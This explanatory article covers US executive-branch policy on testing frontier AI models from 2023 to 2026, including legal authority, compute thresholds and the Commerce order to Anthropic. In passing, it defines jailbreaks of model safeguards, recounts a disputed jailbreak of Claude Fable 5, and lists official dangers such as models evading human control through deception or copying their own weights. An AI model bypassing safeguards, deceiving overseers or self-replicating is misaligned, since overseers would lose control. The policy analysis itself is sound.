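# US executive-branch policy on testing frontier AI models, 2023 to 2026

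## What a president can require of AI developers

Between 2023 and 2026, the Biden and then the Trump administration tried to get the most capable AI models tested for dangerous abilities. Congress passed no statute requiring such tests, so both presidents relied on orders and memoranda to officials, published plans, agreements with companies, and the government's purchasing power. How much a president can require of companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic through these means depends on older law, in large part on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 Supreme Court case over President Truman's seizure of steel mills.

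### Frontier models and how people test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, summarize contracts and answer questions about chemistry. The companies that build frontier models are often called frontier labs; Fortune (2026) gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as examples. A model at the frontier in 2023 looked ordinary by 2026, so anyone who writes a rule about frontier models has to decide which models count and who can change that definition.

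Developers train a frontier model on a vast body of data rather than programming each ability, and they find out what it can do only afterward. Some of the abilities they discover are unwelcome. For example, a model that helps programmers find flaws in their own code can also help criminals find those flaws.

A dangerous-capability test is meant to measure whether a model can do harmful tasks. Testers pick such a task, or a harmless stand-in, give the model tools and time, and record how far it gets. In cybersecurity, the task might be to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. The testers then compare the result with a threshold fixed beforehand, or with what people manage without the model. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because testers with better tools or more patience might have got more out of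 the same model.

The official list of dangers has been fairly stable. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14110, "the 2023 order") lists three: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically against many targets; and escaping human control through deception.

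The 2023 order defines red-teaming, a broader term, as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often by dedicated teams that act as an adversary would. In practice, much of this work tests the safeguards on commercial models, which include filters and training to refuse certain requests. A "jailbreak" is a way of getting around these safeguards. Testers may therefore want to know what a model can do with its safeguards off, and how hard it is for a customer to get the same results with them on.

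Red-teaming a model's filters is easily confused with testing its capabilities, and in June 2026 a lot of money depended on the difference. Someone had found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's newest models. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, described the jailbreak as opening the way to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that it was narrow and had revealed a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared. Neither side denied that the jailbreak existed, but they disagreed about how dangerous it was, and red-teaming the filters cannot settle that without a capability test as well.

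Governments want test results before release because release is hard to reverse. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone with enough computing power can keep a copy permanently. If the developer keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, it can switch the model off, but attackers may already have used it. Early results also give defenders more time to prepare, which is how the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains Trump's order of June 2026. According to the article, only a few companies had the models best at exploiting software flaws, and they had agreed to restrict their use. Other developers would catch up, and some would be less careful, so the government wanted to learn of these abilities in advance and secure the likeliest targets first.

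The drawback of testing models before release is delay. Trump called off a signing event on May 21, 2026, because he disliked the draft, and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The draft would reportedly have asked developers to share their models up to 90 days before release. The version Trump signed twelve days later cut the maximum to 30 days.

### The agencies and their instruments

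Five bodies do most of the work:

- The Department of Commerce is the cabinet department for trade and industry.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), inside Commerce, writes technical standards and houses the government's AI testing body, which began as the AI Safety Institute and has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also inside Commerce, administers export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may go to foreigners.
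- The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect classified networks.
- The Office of Management and Budget, in the White House, prepares the president's budget and instructs agencies on how to manage themselves, including how they use and buy AI.

(Documents from late 2025 onward often call the Defense Department the Department of War, a secondary name that Trump gave it that September.)

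How these bodies act on AI depends on the kind of document they receive. An executive order is a signed directive from the president. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, notes that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, though everyone accepts that presidents may issue them. A draft normally goes to the Office of Management and Budget, which collects comments from the agencies concerned, and then to the Justice Department, which checks its legality. These steps come from an order that President Kennedy signed in 1962, and later presidents have skipped them without legal consequence.

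A national security memorandum is addressed to a list of named officials and deals with defense and intelligence. It has much the same legal effect as an executive order. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2000 that the legal effect of a presidential directive depends on its substance rather than its title. Executive orders generally have to be published in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, but a memorandum is published there only if the president decides that it has general legal effect. Parts of a memorandum can also be kept secret. Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), provides for a classified annex.

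A policy plan, such as *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, states what an administration intends and what it recommends that agencies do. It does not by itself change anyone's legal duties.

An agency rule can impose duties on companies. The agency acts under a power that Congress has given it, publishes a draft, collects public comments and then issues a final rule with the force of law. The process is slow, and a company that thinks the agency has exceeded its authority can sue.

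Voluntary agreements are quicker but weaker. NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer. By June 2026, Google, xAI and Microsoft had also submitted models to CAISI for security testing, according to the law firm Taft's client note *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

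The remaining option is the procurement contract, in which the government sets conditions as a buyer. A company must accept them to make the sale and can lose the business if it breaks them. One policy in NSPM-11 is that no vendor should be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable or materially alter an AI system that American forces depend on. The memorandum is not addressed to AI companies, but it requires officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against such policies. Any waiver can last at most a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's main principles to become contract requirements.

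### Why an order stops at the agency's door

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. A few hours before it was to begin, President Harry Truman signed an executive order directing the secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The secretary told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. They obeyed under protest and sued. The case reached the Supreme Court within weeks, and on June 2 the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, according to Annenberg Classroom, a civics education site.

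Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) rests on the principle that the president's power to issue the seizure order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." Black found no such power in either. Two statutes allowed a president to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and it called the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act of 1950, too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes. Under the Constitution, the president's command of the armed forces did not extend to seizing private factories at home, and the duty to see that the laws are carried out did not make the president a lawmaker.

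Justice Black wrote that Congress could have authorized the seizure of the steel mills, but that Truman could not set a policy for private companies on presidential authority alone.

Courts have since relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson than on Black's. Jackson sorted presidential actions by Congress's position on them. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. In the latter case, the president can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. When Congress has been silent, the action falls in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.

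If a president ordered every AI developer to hand over new models for testing, with no statute behind the order, the government's best argument would be that Congress had been silent and that national security was at stake. That might carry some weight in an emergency. But making private companies submit their products for inspection is normally a job for Congress, and the order would look a good deal like Truman's. Neither Biden nor Trump tried it. For the compulsory part of his 2023 order, Biden went back to the Defense Production Act, this time for its power to demand information from industry. Trump's June 2026 order relies on developers to volunteer.

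Even when a statute gives the president power over companies, the president's order nearly always goes to an official, who then applies it to them. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump used the Defense Production Act to keep meat and poultry plants open. His order was directed to the secretary of agriculture and gave him the power to require companies to perform contracts.

The June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns every task to an official or an agency. It mentions developers only as people who "would be able to" take part in a voluntary framework. Two clauses near the end are standard in modern orders, and readers tend to skip them.

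One clause of the order requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations." The order therefore gives agencies no new powers or money. The lack of new money is a constraint. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities under this order without having specifically requested funds for it in its 2027 budget.

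Under the other clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or its officials. If the National Security Agency missed a deadline in the order, neither a citizen nor a rival developer could sue under the order to enforce it. A company can still argue in court that an agency has broken a statute or the Constitution, which is how the steel companies won.

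An agency can impose binding requirements on a developer when it uses a power granted by Congress. On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

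The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reaches the same conclusion. Under that statute, the Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without a draft rule or public comment. The bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

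It is doubtful that the statute reaches this far. When a customer uses a model over the internet, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not clearly apply already. Just Security said that the "is informed" letter was not a new tool but called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic still complied the same evening. A company whose main product is at stake may comply rather than wait for a court to decide whether the government had the authority to make the demand.

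The June 2 order did not prevent Commerce from using its export powers, which come from Congress. The order's ban on reading it as authority for mandatory licensing applies only to its section on frontier models.

### Five questions for any measure

The steel case and the Anthropic letter suggest checking whether each order, plan or promise is binding. "Binding" here means that the government can enforce the measure against a company that refuses, through a penalty, a court order or the loss of a contract.

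1. Whom does it address? The quickest check is to find each "shall" and see who has to act. In an executive order that is almost always an official, whatever the headlines make of it.

2. Which statute backs it? Many orders open by invoking "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" in general terms, as Truman's did. A named statute is a better sign, and then it matters whether the power Congress granted fits the use. A power to demand information, for instance, is not a power to forbid a release.

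3. What act turns it into a duty on a company? It may be a final rule, a letter from a regulator or a signature on a contract. Until some such act happens, a company can read the order with interest and carry on.

4. What does refusal cost? Sometimes the answer is a fine or a lost sale. Sometimes it is nothing that anyone has written down, which is not quite the same as nothing. Arnold & Porter noticed that the June 2026 order has no word on what happens to developers who stay out, and thought this left agencies room to build incentives. A developer deciding whether to volunteer also knows that the same government buys its products and controls its exports. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance.

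5. What does it take to undo? For an executive order, one signature. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked the revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked that in 2009. The 2023 order on AI went the same way on Trump's first day back in office. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 lasted longer, until NSPM-11 replaced it, as Fudan University (2026) records. A final rule generally takes another rulemaking to remove, and a statute takes Congress. Congress can also write the terms of an order into law, as it did with sanctions on Russia, and after that a president can no longer sign them away.

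### Timeline

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House, and Trump signed a separate executive order. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The order is not listed below because it only replaces the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026; Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The August 2026 framework is listed, although the White House had still not released its text in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

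| Date | Measure | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | Seven AI companies promise the White House to test models before release | Voluntary commitments |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order | Executive order |
| March 28, 2024 | The Office of Management and Budget issues M-24-10 on agencies' own use of AI | Instruction to agencies |
| August 29, 2024 | NIST announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary agreements |
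| September 11, 2024 | The Bureau of Industry and Security proposes reporting duties for AI developers | Draft agency rule |
| October 24, 2024 | Biden signs National Security Memorandum 25, the 2024 memorandum | National security memorandum |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148 | Executive order |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to American AI leadership | Executive order |
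| April 3, 2025 | The Office of Management and Budget issues M-25-21 and M-25-22 on using and buying AI | Instructions to agencies |
| June 2025 | Commerce renames the AI Safety Institute CAISI | Departmental decision |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes *America's AI Action Plan* | Policy plan |
| July 2025 | Trump signs an order on "woke AI" in the federal government | Executive order |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order on a national AI policy framework, aimed at state AI laws | Executive order |
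| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order | Executive order |
| June 5, 2026 | Trump signs NSPM-11, which replaces the 2024 memorandum | National security memorandum |
| June 12, 2026 | Commerce orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models | Letter, probably under export control law |
| August 2026 | The White House finalizes the testing framework under the June 2026 order | Voluntary framework |
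| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Accord | Voluntary agreement |

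## Deciding whether a model was covered by the 2023 order

The 2023 order defined the models it covered by how dangerous they were, and it also set numerical thresholds for the amount of computing used to train them. The thresholds determined whether a company had to report to the Commerce Department. A company planning to train a large model in late 2023 could check the thresholds before training began, but applying the definition required a finished model and a good deal of testing.

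### The definition in section 3(k)

The order called the models it covered "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" is an export-control term for things with both civilian and military uses. A model had to meet all five elements of the definition in section 3(k), which the Federal Register (2023) prints in full.

The model's training data had to be "broad", a word the order did not define. There are clear cases, such as data from much of the public internet, which is broad enough, and a dataset of only chest X-rays, which is too narrow.

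The definition also requires that the model "generally uses self-supervision". In self-supervised training, the model learns to predict a hidden part of the data from the rest, such as the next word of a sentence. Nobody has to label the examples, so developers can use trillions of words. They usually add later stages in which people or programs grade the model's answers. Without the word "generally", a company might have argued that those stages took its model outside the definition.

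The model also had to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", the numbers set during training. Seven billion is too few and 70 billion is enough, but 12 billion is a borderline case. Developers can also change the count. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, point out that pruning a finished model removes parameters without necessarily making it less capable. They add that a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for any given word, can raise the count without adding ability.

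The fourth element is that the model is "applicable across a wide range of contexts". AlphaFold 2 would not meet it, however dangerous it was, because it does little besides predict protein structures.

The last element, danger, is the hardest to judge. The model must be one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order introduces its three dangers (weapons, hacking and escape from human control) with the words "such as by", so they are only examples, and a model that was dangerous in another way could also qualify.

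Each example has a qualifier that a tester would have to interpret. The weapons example requires a model to lower the barrier "substantially" for non-experts. A model that only saves a trained virologist some time might not qualify, so the test participants have to be novices. The hacking example requires a model to find and exploit flaws automatically "against a wide range of potential targets", so helping a skilled attacker with one program isn't enough. The control example covers evading human oversight through "deception or obfuscation", but doesn't specify whether the model does the evading or a person does it with the model's help.

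The phrase "easily modified" covers fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. A model that lacks a dangerous skill still counts if somebody could add the skill with that little computing.

A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards meant to keep users away from its dangerous abilities. For example, a chatbot that could explain how to grow a pathogen still counts if it refuses every such request, because the definition concerns what the model can do, and refusals can fail. A user may find a jailbreak, or a thief may copy the weights and train the refusals away. This clause would have settled one part of the 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, because the strength of Anthropic's filters would not have affected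 whether the model was covered. A developer that left the dangerous material out of the training data would have had a better argument that its model wasn't covered, provided that nobody could easily add the ability back.

### The interim thresholds

A developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and the government wanted to hear about training runs in advance. Section 4.2(a) therefore directed the secretary of commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models. Section 4.2(b) told the secretary to define the technical conditions that would trigger those reports and to update them regularly. Until the secretary did so, these applied:

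- For models in general, training with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.
- For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, more than 10^23 operations.
- For computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, with all the machines in one data center and network links of over 100 gigabits per second connecting them, directly or through other machines.

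The order's model thresholds were based on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, while its cluster threshold was based on computing speed. The cluster threshold applied to whoever owned the machines, whether or not they had trained a model.

Section 3(k) defined the kind of model the government was worried about, but the compute thresholds in section 4.2(b) determined which companies had to report. A company had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations even if it was sure the model was harmless. Unless Commerce changed the conditions, it didn't have to report a model below the applicable threshold, even one that met every element of the definition. The definition mattered more elsewhere in the order, for instance in NIST's task of writing red-teaming guidance, which had no compute threshold.

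The biology threshold fits the definition badly. A model trained mostly on protein sequences hardly has "broad" training data or a wide range of uses, and it may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. It could exceed the threshold while failing three of the definition's five elements. A company's lawyers might have argued that such a model was not a "potential" dual-use foundation model, so the duty did not apply to it.

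Heim and Koessler were unsure that the threshold of 10^23 operations for biology models made sense. Specialized biology tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so many organizations could reach a low threshold, and data quality matters more than compute to what these tools can do. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that a training run of that size costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which some universities can afford. By July 2024, researchers had estimated that one model met the threshold.

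### Working out the numbers

A developer can estimate training compute from the number of parameters and the number of tokens in the training data. (A token is a chunk of text, on average a little shorter than a word.)

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. The computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backward through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

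Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The computation used to train Meta's model was 38% of the threshold, so the reporting requirement did not apply to one of the largest models of its day. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

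The cluster threshold is based on peak speed, but real training runs well below the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. At 40% of its peak, a cluster exactly at the threshold performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, it could train a model at the 10^26-operation threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Developers can also train for longer on a smaller cluster, though Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. In nine months, a cluster about a ninth of the threshold size would reach 10^26 operations. The developer would have had to report the model, but the cluster's owner would not have had to report the cluster.

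The order does not specify the numerical precision of the operations it counts, so the number of chips in a threshold cluster depends on which precision is used. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. The threshold is therefore about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit. A cluster of either size was enormous in 2023 but no longer is. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of its peak, it would perform 10^26 operations in under two days.

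The order also does not define what counts as training. Developers now use a lot of computing power after pretraining, the long first run on raw data, and some use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. The European Union's AI Act, which has its own threshold of 10^25, lists both fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as part of the total. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to recalculate each time. For a model near the order's threshold, the choice could determine whether its developer had to report.

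### Which models crossed 10^26

Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes how Epoch AI does this. Epoch uses the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise it counts operations as described above, or estimates compute from the chips used and the length of the training run. When it knows little about how a model was built, it may infer the compute from benchmark scores. The margin of error is a factor of 3 in either direction for estimates Epoch is confident in, and a factor of 31 for speculative ones.

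These are estimates from Epoch AI's list of mid-2025, except for Grok 4, where the figure comes from Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its findings:

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |
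| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 (low precision) | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 150% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 500% |

No model released in 2024 is known to have exceeded the order's compute threshold. Heim and Koessler found no official report of one by July of that year, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3 as the first in its data. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order. The threshold may still have had some effect, because companies also had to report training that was under way or planned, and xAI was probably training Grok-3 while the order was in force.

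Of the 2025 models, Grok-3 and Grok 4 were clearly over the 10^26 threshold. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is a guess, and Epoch's likely range, from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, includes the threshold. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is below the threshold, but an error of a factor of two would put it over, and a few months later Epoch expected that it had cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4. Developers rarely say whether a model crossed the threshold, but Willison (2025) quotes a note saying that Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a smaller model, to be a 10^26 model.

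There is no reliable count of models above the order's threshold for 2026. In May 2025, Epoch projected that about 10 notable models would exceed it by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80 for 2027. Epoch's 2026 summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Some outside analysts have guessed from Anthropic's chip supply that training Claude Mythos took around 10^27 operations.

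### The case against counting operations

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who wrote a 2024 paper on their limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixing a number in law is therefore "shortsighted".

A computing threshold that covers only the most capable models one year will miss equally capable ones a few years later, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability without the cost of training a large model.

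Developers also use compute to train models after pretraining. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks and probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new methods of training models to reason through a problem in steps. By Epoch's rough estimate, these methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training achieves what previously took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training.

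A user can also run the model for longer on each question, or run it many times and keep the best answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a compute threshold as capable as models above it. Counting that computing toward the threshold wouldn't fix the problem neatly, because coverage would then depend on how people used the model as well as on the model itself.

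Compute can also overstate a model's capability. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. If Epoch's mid-2025 estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is about right, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5.

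### The reply: a cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors tend to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk, but these correlations are loose. They defend the threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, with capability tests then used to determine what the developer must do about them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise treats thresholds as a simple but imprecise first filter.

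For that purpose, timing matters more than precision. Large runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and know the approximate compute before they start. A cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the model. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will usually get a weaker model if the methods are the same. The cost of compute also keeps small companies below the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 run would cost about $70 million, using an optimistic rental price.

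Capability tests do worse on most of these points. Nobody can run them before training, and forecasts of a model's abilities are unreliable. It is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and a company that wants to avoid a rule can choose tests its model will fail.

This is a good defense of the 2023 order in particular, because a company whose model crossed the threshold had to file a report but could still release the model. If the filter caught a harmless model, the developer lost some time on paperwork. If it missed a dangerous one, though, the government might hear nothing, and misses look more likely now than when Heim and Koessler wrote. They expected that later training would not let a model catch up with others that had orders of magnitude more pretraining, and they suggested a safety margin of about one order of magnitude. Epoch's tenfold saving would use up that whole margin.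 Their advice to count only pretraining has held up less well. They estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pretraining compute, while Epoch cites an estimate that developers were scaling up the new reasoning training tenfold every four months.

Regular updates were supposed to keep the threshold useful, but it isn't clear whether to raise or lower it. A given level of ability takes less compute each year as methods improve, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the number of large models is also growing, and a higher threshold would keep the number of reports manageable. Epoch's median projection is more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by 2030, and an office that could read ten companies' reports closely might only skim reports on that many models. Heim and Koessler see the same dilemma and suggest checking the threshold at least every few months. A regulator would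 then adjust it based partly on capability test results.

### What a capability threshold changes

The June 2026 order uses capability instead of compute to decide which models are covered. A model is a "covered frontier model" if its skill at cyber operations passes a threshold that officials set in a classified process. This answers most of Hooker's objection, because coverage depends on how good a model is at breaking into computers, whatever its size. Distillation and more efficient training methods don't help a model avoid coverage, because the test measures the ability however the developer produced it.

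The gain applies only to hacking. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would have met the 2023 definition but falls outside the 2026 category. Results also still depend on how long a model is given to think, so one that falls short of the threshold in a brief test may pass it in a longer one.

Coverage is harder to predict under the 2026 order than it was under the 2023 order. Under the 2023 order, a developer could multiply three numbers before training to find out whether its model would be covered, and an outsider could make a fair guess. Under the 2026 order, a developer has to train the model and have it tested before anyone can compare the result with a threshold that isn't public. The developer may not learn the answer until close to the planned release, when it matters most because the early access requested under the order lasts at most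 30 days. Since the framework is voluntary, a developer that guesses wrong about coverage breaks no rule. If Congress made the same test compulsory, companies would have a much stronger case for being told the threshold.

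## Reporting to the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act

Section 4.2(a) of the 2023 order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to start requiring reports from companies over the thresholds. It cited the Defense Production Act as the legal authority for the requirement.

### What the reports had to contain

The order's text in the Federal Register required developers to provide information "on an ongoing basis" about training, model weights and tests.

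A company had to describe any ongoing or planned work on training a covered model, and how it protected the training process, physically and digitally, against "sophisticated threats". An intruder who can alter the training data may be able to give a model behavior that its developer never notices.

The company had to report who owned the model's weights, who possessed them and what measures protected them from theft. The owner and the possessor can differ, for example when a developer keeps a copy of its model on a cloud provider's servers.

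On tests, it had to report the results of red-teaming and describe what it had done to meet its safety objectives, such as changes that improved the results. NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on these subjects:

- whether the model makes it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
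- whether it can discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them
- whether it can use software or tools to influence "real or virtual events"
- whether it can replicate itself or spread, for instance by copying its weights to another computer and running there

The third subject is the vaguest. Read literally, it covers most tests of AI agents, because a model that can send an email or move money influences real events. The list also omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as deception, all of which appear in the order's own definition of a dual-use foundation model.

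Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report only its existence, location and computing power. Section 4.2(c) required Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers training large models. It relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### Reporting tests without having to run them

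Section 4.2(a) of the order told the secretary to require companies "to provide" information, reports or records, but it didn't require them to test their models or produce test results they didn't have. The interim wording is clearer, because it covers the results of any red-team testing "that the company has conducted". Under that wording, a company that had done no red-teaming could truthfully report no results. Some early readers thought that the order did require testing. A law firm's summary, Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), described it as requiring red-teaming as well as reports.

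Covington's reading has some support. Once NIST's guidance existed, companies were to report their models' performance in tests "based on" that guidance, which seems to imply that somebody would run such tests. But the wording didn't order anyone to run them, and a company that tested by its own methods could have argued that its results weren't based on the guidance and didn't have to be reported.

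The reporting duty therefore burdened careful companies more than careless ones. A developer that looked hard for dangerous abilities might find some and have to tell the government, while one that didn't look had little to report. The leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models, so reporting no test results would have been awkward for them. That pressure came from the promise and their reputations, not from the reporting duty, so a newcomer that had promised nothing would have felt little of it.

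### The power to demand information

The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, the first year of the Korean War. Congress has let most of its original parts lapse, including the power to requisition property, which expired in 1953. Among the surviving parts, Title I lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers, and Title III lets it pay industry to expand production. Biden's reporting requirement rested instead on section 705, one of the general provisions in Title VII.

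Section 705 gives the president broad power to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require people to keep records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, whenever necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. An earlier executive order had passed it to the Commerce Department, which gave it to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau uses it to survey particular industries, typically on topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and research.

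The bureau's draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), explained how asking chatbot developers about bioweapons tests relates to national defense. Makers of military aircraft, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, the bureau argued, and they will need the most capable models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore needs to know who is building such models and whether defense suppliers will be able to get them. The government also needs to know whether the models are reliable, because a malfunction in a weapon can kill people, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Finally, it needs to know what dangerous things the models can do so that it can prepare for enemies who may use similar ones.

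The argument's later steps are weaker. Counting the firms that can supply an important input is an ordinary industrial survey, but the last step treats the product itself as a threat. By that reasoning, section 705 could cover almost any dangerous technology. The Act's definition of national defense does help the bureau, because it includes homeland security and critical infrastructure protection. But critics such as the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, objected to using a Cold War statute this way.

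The government can compel companies to report, but it may not publish what they submit as confidential unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. This makes it easier for companies to be frank about weaknesses in their models or security, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone acted on a worrying report.
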